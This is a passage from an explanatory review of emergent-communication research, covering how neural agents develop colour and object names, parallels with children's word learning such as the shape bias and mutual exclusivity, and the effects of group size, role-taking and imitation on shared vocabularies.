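Agents with a more complex language would have won more rounds, so the task alone doesn't explain why they kept theirs simple. Chaabouni and colleagues traced the simplicity to the use of whole symbols. They compared agents that always sent one whole symbol with agents that sent blends of symbols during training. A blend of 70% of one symbol and 30% of another, for example, can carry finer distinctions than either symbol alone. Smoother blends led to more complex languages, and the smoothest blends also moved the languages away from the limit. A larger sender network made the language even simpler, but only when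 the sender had to use whole symbols.

The simplest languages the agents settled on had three words, even when the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough to win every round. Two-word systems are also extremely rare among human languages, and the researchers have no explanation for either fact.

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues had already found a near-optimal trade-off in a different game, in which the receiver had to work out the colour from the word alone (*A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, 2020), so the result doesn't depend on one game design.

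Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with discrete symbols and doesn't depend on specific biological limits of people. This holds for the effort of speaking, since the agents made no physical effort to communicate, but not for perception. The agents received each colour chip as three coordinates in a colour space designed to match human vision, so colours that look alike to people were close together for the agents too. The experiment shows that networks given human colour vision and discrete symbols divide up colours efficiently. Networks with another kind of vision might also do so efficiently, but with quite different boundaries.

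Even with human colour vision, agents can develop efficient colour categories that differ from human ones. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) found many highly efficient systems that don't closely resemble any human one, and reported that the 2021 agents' systems also deviated from human ones. When networks both communicated and passed their language to new learners, their systems became efficient and more like human ones. Neither process alone had this effect as clearly.

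Colour categories may also begin before there are any words. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* used a matching task from animal studies to locate borders between colour categories in a vision network trained to recognise objects.

### Naming things in context

People rarely name a thing in isolation. *Player* is enough to distinguish a man from a dog, but on a baseball field a speaker may need *batter*. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) trained agents on everyday photographs. Both agents saw a target and a distractor, which was the object in the same photograph that looked most like the target, but only the sender knew which was which. The researchers then removed the distractor and compared the agents' names for about 25,000 objects with those that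 English speakers had given.

The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents, varying the weights given to three aims: picking the right object, letting the receiver rebuild the sender's internal picture of the target from the word (informativeness), and keeping complexity low. In the table, a mismatch of 0 would mean that the agents grouped objects exactly as English speakers do.

| Aim of training | Mismatch with English | Difference from English in number of words | Rounds won |
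|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right object only | 0.84 | 559 | 95% |
| Informativeness only | 0.60 | 1,687 | 83% |
| Low complexity only | 0.99 | 381 | 58% |
| Mixture closest to English | 0.55 | 22 | 72% |

Agents trained only to win did so most often, and they developed a vocabulary very unlike English. Their receivers could not rebuild the target from the word, so the words worked only when both objects were in view, much like the symbols agents used to compare two photographs in 2018.

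Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that agents need all three aims, informativeness, low complexity and winning, to develop a human-like vocabulary. The mixture closest to English gave a weight of 0.98 to informativeness, 0.015 to low complexity and 0.005 to winning. The small weight on complexity clearly mattered, because without it the agents used far too many words. The evidence for winning is weaker than for the other two aims, because the table doesn't show what the agents would lose if its weight were zero. The researchers also chose this mixture because it was closest to English, so its score shows how close these agents can get and doesn't test a prediction made in advance. Unusual objects caused part of the remaining mismatch, which fell to 0.45 for objects typical of their category.

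Context can also simplify the vocabulary. According to *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, agents that share a context can use a language that is easier to produce, because the listener infers more of the meaning from that context.

### What a vision network leaves out

Agents can't name a category if they can't perceive the difference behind it. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, tested this with simulated clips of two identical-looking balls colliding. The clips varied in how much heavier one ball was than the other and how bouncy they were. The difference in mass shows only in how fast the balls move after the collision, so it can't be seen in a single frame. Senders described the clips, and a receiver had to judge which of two clips had the higher value for each property.

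The senders saw the clips through one of two pretrained vision networks, DINOv2, trained on still images, or V-JEPA 2, trained on video. With four senders per clip, the receiver got 77.7% of new combinations right with the image-trained network and 87.4% with the video-trained one. Using a larger image-trained network (74.6%) or showing the image-trained network more frames (71.6%) did not help. With a single sender and a two-symbol message, the two networks gave nearly the same results (73.4% and 75.0%), so a short message can obscure the advantage of a better vision network.

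Letting the vision network adapt to the game did not help. When Kaszyński let the image-trained network keep learning on an easier task with a ball on a ramp, accuracy on new combinations fell from 78.0% to 67.8%. Ohmer and colleagues had also found that vision improved overall only while they kept training it on a second task.

### Senders that each see part of a clip

Kaszyński used the ramp task to study a different limit on perception. A ball slides down a ramp and bounces on the ground, revealing its friction and elasticity. Each property had five values, and training left out five of the 25 combinations. A message had two positions with five possible symbols each. Kaszyński trained the sender with three receivers at once and replaced all three with untrained ones at regular intervals, much as in Li and Bowling's experiments. Kaszyński counted a code as compositional if its positional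 disentanglement was above 0.4, meaning that each position mostly encoded one property.

| Senders | Messages available for each clip | Compositional runs | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per ball, seeing the whole clip | 25 | 43 of 80 (54%) | 76.7% |
| One per ball, seeing the whole clip, with longer messages | 625 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 87.1% |
| Three, each seeing part of the clip | 15,625 | 20 of 20 | 98.1% |
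| Four, each seeing two consecutive frames | 390,625 | 80 of 80 | 98.3% |
| Four, each seeing randomly chosen frames | 390,625 | 20 of 20 | 97.3% |

Kaszyński calls the first condition "two agents", but the two senders watched different balls, so each saw its whole clip. The four senders divided one clip between them. Because the frames were random, it can't be that one sender saw only the slide and another only the bounce, leaving each with a single property to report. Kaszyński concludes that the receiver has to combine messages from separate observers, which pushes each message to be about a recognisable property.

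The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from two others. Kaszyński describes the single sender with longer messages as having the same channel capacity as the four senders, but it had four symbols while they had eight between them, so the cause could be their greater capacity. None of the controls gave several senders the whole clip, so the cause could also be the number of separate senders rather than their partial views.

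The setup also provided some of the structure. Before the game, the senders' networks were trained to compare balls on both properties without messages, and during the game the receiver answered a separate question about each property. Agents that already distinguish elasticity from friction only have to put them in different positions in the message, whereas agents in most signalling games also have to discover the features.

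A test on real video of falling objects, where the properties were mass and bounciness, gave a similar pattern. The codes were compositional in two of ten runs with one sender, three of ten with two, and nine of ten with four. But the share of cases in which the receiver got both properties right barely changed, at 50.8%, 55.0% and 52.8%.

Partial views are still worth studying as a constraint because they limit agents differently than a small memory or a heavy penalty on speaking does. A sender that sees only two frames can store and say as much as before, but it lacks some of the evidence, and only the receiver can combine the senders' messages. An experiment with four senders that each see the whole clip would show whether the missing evidence makes the code compositional.

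## What has been borrowed from research on how children learn words?

A child who can tell things apart still has to work out what a new word refers to. If an adult says "spoon" while holding one, the word could mean that particular spoon, its colour, its handle or anything made of metal. Yet children learn words quickly, and psychologists have described several habits that narrow down the possibilities. Researchers have tried to produce the same habits in artificial learners, partly to find out where the habits come from.

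### Words for things of the same shape

In one common test, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and calls it a "dax". The child then picks which of two other objects is also a dax: one with the same shape but a different colour, or one with the same colour but a different shape. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the same shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, which pools 71 studies, confirms that the bias exists. But the results vary enormously from study to study, most of the children spoke English, and journals may have favoured positive findings. The bias is strongest for manufactured things such as tools, and often disappears for foods and substances.

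A learner can pick up such a habit from the words it is taught. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), simulated agents that learned eight shape words and eight colour words came to apply new words to objects of the same colour. Agents developed a clear shape bias only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. The researchers chose these words, so the experiment can't explain how human languages came to have so many nouns for shapes.

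Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*, looked for the source of the shape bias in what people need to tell apart. Their agents invented a language for 320 kinds of computer-drawn object, combining ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. In each signalling game, the listener had to pick out the target from among three distractors, and saw it from a different angle than the speaker did. The angles differed because agents that see identical pictures tend to describe where the object is in the picture instead of what it looks like.

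They then varied the share of "shape games", in which the target and the distractors differed only in shape. In the other games, the program picked the four objects at random. After training, they tested the agents on shape games and on the equivalent colour games, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Agents trained without shape games did better on colour than on shape, as did the ordinary vision networks described earlier. As the share of shape games rose, the agents got better at telling shapes apart and worse at telling colours apart. The shape bias was strongest in agents trained on 40% shape games.

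Practice with shapes harms colour words because random games rarely require the agents to name both. A message that gives only the shape wins about 86% of random games, and one that gives only the colour wins about 83%. Once shape games have forced the agents to name shapes, naming colours as well gains them little. Random games that only colour can settle are rare, at about 0.001%.

The researchers next passed the language on to new agents, which played first with a teacher from the previous generation, whose weights stayed fixed, and then with each other. The first teachers were the agents with the strongest shape bias. The bias lasted for all 14 generations when 40% of the games were still shape games, but when all games were random, it was gone by the end and accuracy on colour was rising. As in the chains of Griffiths and Kalish, the learners' own preferences eventually had more influence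 than the language they started from.

Portelance and colleagues suggest that people need to distinguish shapes because shape often determines what a thing is for. A hammer has to be hammer-shaped, but it can be any colour. This would explain why the shape bias is weak for foods. The simulation shows that a frequent need to distinguish shapes can produce a shape-based vocabulary. It doesn't show that people have this need as often, because the researchers chose its frequency and nobody has measured it for people in the same terms.

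All 320 objects appeared in training, and the researchers measured which distinctions the agents could communicate. Unlike researchers who test children, they also did not introduce a new word for a new object and see how the agents extended it.

### A new word for the thing without a name

If a child sees a cup and an unfamiliar kitchen tool, and an adult says, "Show me the dax," the child will usually point to the tool. Psychologists use the term mutual exclusivity for children's assumption that a new word names the object they have no name for. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes Markman and Wachtel's 1988 experiments, which made it well known. Three-year-olds applied the new word to the unfamiliar object. If only a familiar object was present, they tended to take the word as the name of one of its parts or properties.

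One explanation is that children expect each thing to have one name. Another is that they reason about the speaker: if she had wanted the cup, she would have said "cup", so she must mean the other thing.

Le and Barner (2026), in *The role of epistemic reasoning in mutual exclusivity inferences*, tested the second explanation with a puppet called Percy, who said he knew the names of two of three objects. While Percy was under the table, two people named one of those two objects, either teaching the name as an existing word or making it up on the spot. Percy then came back and asked for something by a different name. If listeners think about what Percy knows, they should rule out the named object when its name is an established word, but have less reason to do so when the name was invented while he was away.

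Adults behaved this way, scoring 0.68 for taught words and 0.29 for invented ones on a scale where 1 means always choosing the other object whose name Percy knew and −1 means always choosing the named one. Children aged three and a half to five scored 0.12 and −0.05, a difference that could be due to chance, although it grew with age. Infants show mutual exclusivity at 12 months, so it may begin without any reasoning about speakers and draw on such reasoning later. The task was also complicated, which may have hidden what the younger children could do.

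Neural networks do not have a mutual exclusivity bias by default, as *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2019) pointed out. When given something unfamiliar, they tend to choose a familiar answer. Training rewards only the answers that appear in the training data, so the network learns to avoid all others.

### What the listener thinks the speaker would have said

Ohmer, König and Franke (2020), in *Reinforcement of Semantic Representations in Pragmatic Agents*, built agents that reason about each other's choices. Each agent has a table with a number for every pair of object and word, which records how well the word suits the object. A literal listener $L_0$ who hears a word $w$ picks an object $o$ in proportion to these numbers, $B(o,w)$. A reasoning listener $L_1$ instead imagines a speaker $S$ who chooses words with a literal listener in mind:

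$$L_0(o \mid w) \propto B(o,w), \qquad S(w \mid o) \propto L_0(o \mid w)^5, \qquad L_1(o \mid w) \propto S(w \mid o)$$

The sign $\propto$ means the numbers are rescaled to add up to 1. The fifth power makes the speaker strongly prefer the clearer word.

For example, suppose there are two objects, a cup and a whisk, and two words, *cup* and *dax*. The listener has learned that *cup* suits the cup (0.9) better than the whisk (0.1). It has never heard *dax*, so it scores *dax* 0.5 for both objects.

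1. A literal listener who hears *dax* can only guess, with a 50% chance for each object.
2. A speaker who wants the cup compares 0.9 for *cup* with 0.5 for *dax*. Raised to the fifth power, these become 0.59 and 0.03, so the speaker says *cup* 95% of the time and *dax* 5%.
3. A speaker who wants the whisk compares 0.1 with 0.5. The fifth powers are 0.00001 and 0.03, so this speaker practically always says *dax*.
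4. The reasoning listener who hears *dax* therefore weighs 0.05 for the cup against 1 for the whisk. After rescaling, it picks the whisk 95% of the time.

The researchers tested this in two settings, with 100 runs of each version. In one, a listener learned a fixed set of words from a speaker. In the other, two agents invented a code in a signalling game. Training left out one or two items. The table shows how often the listener chose the unfamiliar object when it was the right answer. These rates are converted from the researchers' index.

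| Setting, with one item held back | Chance | Literal agents | Reasoning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener learns given words, 10 objects | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Two agents invent a code, 3 objects | 33% | 0% | 99% |
| Two agents invent a code, 10 objects | 10% | 0% | 86% |

The literal pairs never chose the new object, because choosing it had never earned a reward.

Reasoning also changed what the agents learned. When a literal listener correctly picks the cup on hearing *cup*, training adjusts only the numbers for that word. The reasoning listener's choice depends on the whole table, so the same success also strengthens the link between *dax* and the whisk. To check this, the researchers gave literal agents the tables that reasoning agents had learned, and the literal agents then showed a weaker form of the bias. An expectation that each thing has one name can therefore come from reasoning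 about speakers, so the two explanations of the children's behaviour may be compatible.

The same effect helps with rare words. A second experiment used ten objects whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the most common came up in about 34% of rounds and the rarest in about 3%. Literal agents learned more slowly than when all objects were equally common, presumably because they had to wait for the rare ones to come up. Reasoning agents also learned something about the rare words from every round with a common one. They learned about equally fast in both cases, and faster than literal agents throughout.

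The game made this easy, though. It had exactly as many words as objects, so an unused word and an unused object had to belong together. The table also had a place ready for each new object, whereas a network that takes images as input must first detect that an object is new. A follow-up by the same team, *Mutual Exclusivity in Pragmatic Agents* (2021), outlined a version with a deep network that showed the bias without access to the new items during training.

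Learners can also develop the bias without a partner. *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024) trained a network to match spoken words with pictures. The network matched new words to new objects under every starting condition tested, and did so most strongly when it began with more prior knowledge, especially of images. *Deep daxes*, by Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda, also traces mutual exclusivity in word-learning networks to both learning biases and strategies for interpreting a speaker. Reasoning about the speaker is therefore one sufficient cause among several, at least in networks. Bilingual and trilingual children have a weaker bias than children who speak one language, which suggests that experience with second names for things matters too.

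### Starting small

Children have poorer memories than adults but often end up speaking a new language better. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children's limited memory helps to explain their success, an idea known as "less is more". A learner who can hold only a little in memory at a time has fewer possible patterns to consider, and may find the basic ones sooner.

The best-known test of the idea is Elman's (1993) *Learning and development in neural networks*, which trained recurrent networks on sentences with embedded clauses. In *The boys who chase the dog are tired*, for example, the verb has to agree with *boys*, not the nearer *dog*. Networks with a full memory from the start failed to learn the task, but they succeeded if their memory began very short and gradually grew. An earlier version, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, reports that gradually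 making the sentences more complex also worked.

Both methods have the same effect on what the network learns from. A network with a short memory can't connect *boys* with a verb six words later, so at first it gets only fragments of long sentences. It learns noun-verb agreement from these short stretches and can build on that when its memory can span a whole clause.

Later, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* reported that recurrent networks could learn an artificial language without simplified input at the start. This may be because networks often learn the strongest patterns first without help, as the deep networks of Jarvis and colleagues did. Children's advantage over adults may also have other causes, such as more time and practice.

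Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, tested a related idea in language models, which learn from human text and do not communicate with a partner. They used a collection of 100 million words, meant to be closer to a child's experience than the trillions that large models train on. They split it into pieces of 64 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and trained a separate model for each length. A model trained on 64-token pieces never has to connect words more than 64 tokens apart.

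The best length depended on the test. Among transformers, the design behind most large language models, those trained on pieces of 64 to 256 tokens did best on grammar. Those trained on pieces of at least 4,096 tokens did best at forming new words by analogy, as in *available* and *availability*, with up to 90% correct. Mamba models, which have a different design, did best on that test with pieces of only 128 tokens. The transformer trained on the longest pieces best predicted people's eye movements and reading times, so a short memory did not bring the model closer to human reading.

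This is weak support for starting small, because each model's pieces stayed the same length throughout training, so no model's memory grew. Shorter pieces also let a model adjust its weights more often on the same text, which could explain the better grammar without any benefit from a limited memory.

All the evidence in this part of the debate comes from networks that learn an existing language. Agents that invent a language face a different problem, because a short memory also limits what they can create. Rita and colleagues in effect started big, because their agents could send long messages at first and had to shorten them later. To test Elman's idea in a signalling game, researchers could start both agents with a short memory, lengthen it during training, and compare their code with that of agents that had a long memory from the start.

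### Learners with bodies

Children have more control over what they see than agents in a signalling game do. When a toddler picks up a toy, it fills most of their view, so if a parent names it then, the word could refer to little else. Researchers in developmental robotics build physical or simulated robots to study how a body, its surroundings and other people shape learning.

*Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller, 2019) reviews this work and describes how the geometry of hands and eyes can create good conditions for learning first words before the brain does any calculation. Many of these models also include curiosity, a reward that comes from the learner's own experience instead of from success at a task. In some models of early speech, for example, the learner makes sounds and gets a higher reward for more noticeable ones, much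 as a baby might babble for pleasure. Other people also guide the learner by looking and pointing, and robots can learn words by interacting with them.

Most agents in emergent language research have none of this, and they receive their reward at the end of every round. Caregivers react less regularly, and their reactions depend on what the child is doing at the time.

The word-learning models also leave out much of the child's task. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that many models receive speech already divided into words and scenes already divided into objects. Infants have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound while working out what people are talking about. Robots that learn from raw sound and images depend on fewer of these simplifications, but as of 2019 nobody had shown that they could handle the amount and variety of input a child gets.

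Children's memory, eyesight and understanding of other minds also develop while they learn words, whereas most agents keep the same design throughout training. The agents of Portelance and colleagues played 896,000 games in each phase of training, but a child may learn a word from a few examples. Children rely on shape more for tools than for foods. The shape-bias agents had only one kind of object to talk about, and the researchers left for future work the question of whether agents can learn when shape matters.

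## Do role-taking, imitation and group size matter?

A child hears many people, who don't all talk alike, whereas most agents in these experiments have only one partner. Linguists suspect that the number of speakers affects a language. In 2010 Lupyan and Dale compared some 2,000 languages and found that those with more speakers tend to have simpler grammars, with fewer word endings and irregular forms. Their vocabularies tend to be larger, as *Simpler grammar, larger vocabulary* points out.

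Large communities also have more adult learners and more contact with outsiders, and their members are less likely to know each other. Any of these could simplify a grammar. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, reject the idea that such societies have simpler languages. An experiment can isolate the effect of group size, which is hard to do by comparing existing languages.

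### Groups of four and groups of eight

Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, had 144 Dutch-speaking adults invent languages in 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. Each group began by making up nonsense names for eight scenes of moving shapes. The members then played 14 rounds in pairs, changing partners after each round. Partners took turns typing a label for a scene, and the other partner had to pick that scene out of eight. The researchers kept adding scenes until there were 23, so players repeatedly needed labels for scenes nobody had named.

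Everyone played the same amount. Each pair met at least four times in the groups of four and twice in the groups of eight.

The larger groups developed structure faster, and their final languages scored 0.11 higher on topographic similarity. Some small groups never got beyond a separate label for each scene and others developed highly structured languages, while the large groups reached similar levels of structure. In *Community size matters when people create a new language*, Raviv suggests that widely spoken languages may therefore resemble each other more than languages with few speakers do. Members of large groups understood each other as well as members of small groups did and used equally similar labels, although each had to agree with seven partners instead of three.

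The usual explanation is memory. A person who remembered every partner's own label for every scene would need 69 labels in a group of four and 161 in a group of eight. A few word parts for shapes and directions are easier to remember and can be used with every partner. Galke and colleagues therefore argued in 2022 that limited memory pushes larger groups towards compositional languages. People can adjust to particular partners, but *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) suggests that they fall back on what they have heard from everyone when adjusting brings no advantage.

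The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. The more the labels for a scene varied within a group, the more structure increased by the next round, which fits the idea that people look for rules once there are too many variants to memorise. But both the variety of labels and the growth in structure fell over the rounds, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The analysis controlled for how often partners had met but not for the round.

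In earlier studies, people learned a language on their own from one or several speakers, and the number of speakers made no difference. *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* states the same conclusion in its title. Raviv and colleagues reply that these studies did not test whether people create structure.

*The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* proposes a different mechanism, in which larger groups produce more variants and the ones that are easier to learn survive. In its drawing game, members of a group of eight at first drew *museum* as two people looking at an exhibit, a room with a painting, or a building with a dinosaur inside. A pair who play only with each other have fewer variants to choose from.

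### More agents without more structure

Neural populations did not show the effect seen in humans. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained 1, 10 or 50 pairs of speakers and listeners, matching speakers with random listeners at each step. The listener had to use a ten-symbol message to pick the right picture out of 1,024. The table shows how often agents succeeded with new pictures.

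| Population | Faces | Photographs of many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with speakers imitating the best speaker | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The researchers used the best single pair as a comparison because training ten separate pairs takes about as much computing as training a population of ten pairs. Compared with that pair, a larger population gave no consistent benefit. Imitation helped more. At intervals, the program took a random group of speakers, chose the one with the best recent record, and trained the others to send the same messages.

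We can learn little about structure from these results, since the comparison between populations relied on accuracy, resistance to noise and how well new listeners learned the code. Rita, Strub and colleagues measured structure directly in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (2022). They used 256 objects with four features each and populations of two to 20 speakers with as many listeners. As populations grew, topographic similarity stayed almost constant (a correlation of −0.15 with size), and individual speakers became less consistent in how they named an object.

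### Fast speakers and slow listeners

Rita and colleagues suspected that the agents were too similar. People learn at different speeds, but every agent in these populations learned in the same way. The researchers varied learning speed by changing the probability that an agent adjusted its weights after a game.

The first experiment had two speakers and two listeners. The agents' absolute learning speeds hardly mattered, but the ratio between the speakers' and listeners' speeds did. When speakers learned much faster than listeners, the speakers agreed with each other, the code became more compositional, and listeners understood messages about nearly all new objects. When listeners learned faster, the opposite happened.

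A fast listener soon learns whatever code the speaker uses. Any unambiguous code then earns the full reward, so the speaker gains no reward by improving it. A slow listener hardly changes between the speaker's updates, so the speaker has to find messages the listener can already interpret. Rita and colleagues suggest that fast speakers therefore settle on codes that are easy to teach, which Li and Bowling had found to be compositional.

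When the researchers gave every agent in a population its own random speed, size did matter. Between two and 20 speakers, topographic similarity rose by 22% on average and scores varied half as much from run to run, although the correlation between similarity and size was only 0.21. However, no population did better than two speakers and two listeners with the best combination of speeds.

The researchers think that a larger population is more likely to include a very slow listener, which forces every speaker to be clear. They attribute the smaller variation among large populations to the law of large numbers, since the average speed in a big population is nearly the same every time. Raviv and colleagues suggest that the same law may explain why their larger human groups were more alike. The slow-listener explanation has little to do with the human one, because no agent in these populations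 runs out of memory. Rita and colleagues say it is unclear how training speed relates to human behaviour.

### How a listener learns everyone's private code

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, found a more basic reason why size had no effect. They worked out what a listener with enough capacity would learn if it trained with every speaker in the population. If speaker $i$ sends message $m$ for object $x$ with probability $\pi_i(m \mid x)$, and $p(x)$ is how often the object comes up, the best listener believes that the message means $x$ with probability

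$$\rho(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\sum_i \pi_i(m \mid x)}{\sum_y p(y)\sum_i \pi_i(m \mid y)}$$

Summing over $i$ treats all the speakers as one speaker with many synonyms. Suppose speaker A sends *ka* for a red ball and speaker B sends *mo*. The listener learns that both mean a red ball, and neither speaker gains by changing. The listener has trouble only if B also uses *ka* for something else, such as a blue cube. If the two objects are equally common, the listener must then guess which one *ka* means.

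Such clashes are very unlikely when there are enough messages. Michel and colleagues' agents had about ten trillion possible messages for 10,000 objects. Even 25 speakers with entirely separate codes would need only 250,000. Adding speakers therefore doesn't change which codes the training rewards, and nothing pushes them towards a common language.

To see what happens when agents meet strangers, the researchers arranged 20 speaker-listener pairs in a ring and trained each pair only with itself and its two neighbours. In the standard version, listeners learned from every speaker they met. In the other, they learned only from their own speaker. Speakers still got a reward when a neighbour's listener understood them, but only if they talked as the neighbour's own speaker did.

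| Training | Photographs: familiar partners | Photographs: new partners | Feature lists: familiar partners | Feature lists: new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Listener tied to its own speaker | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 40.4% |

With standard training, agents could understand almost no others they had not met. The tie helped greatly with photographs but less reliably with feature lists, where results varied widely between pairs.

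The tie also brought back an effect of group size. When every agent could meet every other, standard training gave a topographic similarity of about 0.30 with both three pairs and 20 pairs. With the tie, populations of 20 scored 0.10 higher than populations of five. Similarity fell when listeners also learned from other speakers, even with a probability of only 0.1.

Galke and Raviv list two changes that resolved the mismatch between people and networks: making the agents differ from one another, and tying each agent's listener to its speaker. That gives the changes too much credit, because both produce the human result without the memory limit that supposedly causes it in people. Tying is also an odd way to model a listener, since people learn words by hearing others use them and these listeners learn only from their own speaker.

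### Agents that speak, listen and imitate

Toquebiau and colleagues let listeners learn from others again and had the same agents speak. They drew on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that people learn from others by observing what they do, grasping the intention behind it, and reproducing it. Successful behaviour can then accumulate, which Tomasello and colleagues call a ratchet effect. In this view, such cultural learning is the main reason people have languages.

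In each game, two agents from the population see the same objects, and the speaker names one of them, the topic, using one of 100 symbols. The agents cannot see each other's internal numbers, and no central program controls which symbols they prefer. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, had already produced shared vocabularies without central control, even among agents with faulty sensors.

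Each agent has one small network that turns objects into rows of numbers and another that does the same for symbols. As in the 2018 game, the listener chooses by how well an object's row matches the message's. A speaker also takes the other objects into account. It scores each symbol $w$ for the topic $t$ by roughly the following, where sim is the similarity between two rows:

$$\delta(t, w) = \text{sim}(t, w) - \max_{j \neq t}\, \text{sim}(j, w)$$

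Suppose the topic is a dark blue patch next to a light blue one and a red one. One symbol has a similarity of 2.0 with the topic and 1.8 with the light blue patch, so it scores 0.2. Another has a similarity of 1.5 with the topic and at most 0.3 with either of the others, so it scores 1.2. The speaker will nearly always choose the second symbol, because it better distinguishes the topic from the other patches. Without this comparison, agents won only 38% of games with ten faces in view.

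Because the same two networks serve both roles, everything an agent learns as a listener changes what it will say as a speaker. The researchers strengthened this link with an imitation rule. After each game, the listener adjusts its weights to reduce

$$-\log p_L(t \mid w) \;-\; 0.2\, \log \pi_L(w \mid t)$$

The first term makes the listener more likely to pick the right object when it hears this symbol. The second makes the listener more likely to use the symbol when it speaks about the same object among the same alternatives. The second term has this effect even after a misunderstanding, because the game then reveals the topic.

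Toquebiau and colleagues measured conventionality as the probability that two randomly chosen agents would use the same symbol for the same topic. If eight of ten agents choose one symbol and two choose another, the score is $(8 \times 7 + 2 \times 1)/(10 \times 9)$, or 64%. They compared their agents with agents that lacked the imitation rule, and with populations in which half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. The table gives conventionality after two million games among ten agents, with the share of games won in brackets.

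| What the agents saw | Both roles, with imitation | Both roles, no imitation | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 93% (99.1%) | 76% (99.5%) | 6% (97.4%) |
| Two objects in a photograph | 94% (99.6%) | 54% (99.1%) | 2% (97.9%) |
| Ten faces | 83% (97.4%) | 68% (98.6%) | 14% (88.5%) |
| Ten everyday scenes | 82% (96.5%) | 67% (97.9%) | 10% (82.6%) |

On colours, all three kinds of population won more than 97% of games, but the agents with fixed roles hardly ever used the same symbol for the same thing. Comparing the two columns without imitation is the fairest test of role-taking, and the difference there is also large. Imitation added another 14 to 40 points.

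Imitation did much less for agents with fixed roles. A listener that never speaks can learn which symbol it would have used, but it never uses that symbol. On faces, adding imitation raised conventionality from 14% to 19%, and the agents won slightly fewer games.

More training didn't make the fixed speakers agree either. The researchers trained them until they won 95% of games with faces, which took about 20 million games instead of half a million. Their conventionality was then 16%, compared with 74% for agents that took both roles. As in the analysis by Michel and colleagues, the listeners had learned each speaker's private code. An agent that also speaks tends to reuse the symbols it understands, so a symbol that works for one agent can spread to the rest.

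With only 100 symbols, private codes must overlap. The agents with both roles needed about 36 symbols for most of what they said about faces, and five separate codes of that size would take 180. This overlap may be why the fixed-role agents did worse on faces than on colours. A test with other vocabulary sizes is consistent with this. The fixed speakers agreed 81% of the time with ten symbols, which were too few for private codes, and 6% of the time with 500. Agents with both roles settled on 31 to 35 symbols whenever at least 35 were available.

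The imitation rule captures only part of Tomasello's account. The listener knows the topic, so it copies a symbol together with its purpose, but it never has to work out what the speaker intended. When the researchers gave imitation as much weight as understanding, conventionality on faces rose to 87%, but agents won only 89% of games.

Agreement does not make a vocabulary human-like either. In the photographs with two objects, about four symbols covered 95% of what the agents said, since a vague word is usually enough to tell two things apart. For faces, symbols stood for combinations of traits. One went with smiling, young, blond people, and another with older, grey-haired men.

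### Newcomers and a thousand agents

A shared language should be easier for newcomers to learn, since everyone they meet uses the same words. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this with 100 agents and the colour game. They trained populations with different amounts of imitation until each population won 95% of games, then added an untrained agent that only listened. The new agent needed about 10,000 games to reach 95% when the population had not used imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had its full weight.

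More imitation also left the newcomer with fewer symbols to learn. The researchers mention both advantages, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A small vocabulary might be quick to learn even if speakers disagreed about some of it.

The researchers then varied the size of the population in the photograph game, giving each agent an average of 100,000 games.

| Agents | Games won | Conventionality |
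|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Larger populations took longer to reach the same level, because a useful symbol has to spread to more agents, but they eventually agreed just as well.

Frequent partner changes seem to matter more than the number of agents. In most neural experiments, two agents play a large batch of games before either adjusts its weights. Toquebiau and colleagues updated their agents after every game and then drew new partners. With 100 agents communicating about faces, success and conventionality both fell as the batches grew from ten games to 500. Success also fell when partners stayed together for many games but still learned after each one, perhaps because they adapted to each other and became worse at communicating with everyone else.

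None of this tests the human finding about grammar, that larger groups developed labels with one part for the shape and another for the direction. A single symbol has no parts, so a population can agree completely on its symbols without having any grammar. Toquebiau and colleagues propose giving their agents a recurrent network so they can send sequences.

Longer messages would still not test the memory explanation. Galke and colleagues suggest making the networks too small to store a separate message for each meaning from every agent. In these experiments, a listener also doesn't know who is speaking, so it can't remember, as members of a small group can, that one person has an odd word for something. Galke and Raviv see agents that keep track of what each partner knows as a promising next step. If small networks with this ability kept each partner's odd words in small groups and dropped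 them for shared rules in large ones, that would be much better evidence that memory causes the effect in people.

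## What changes when the agents already know human language?

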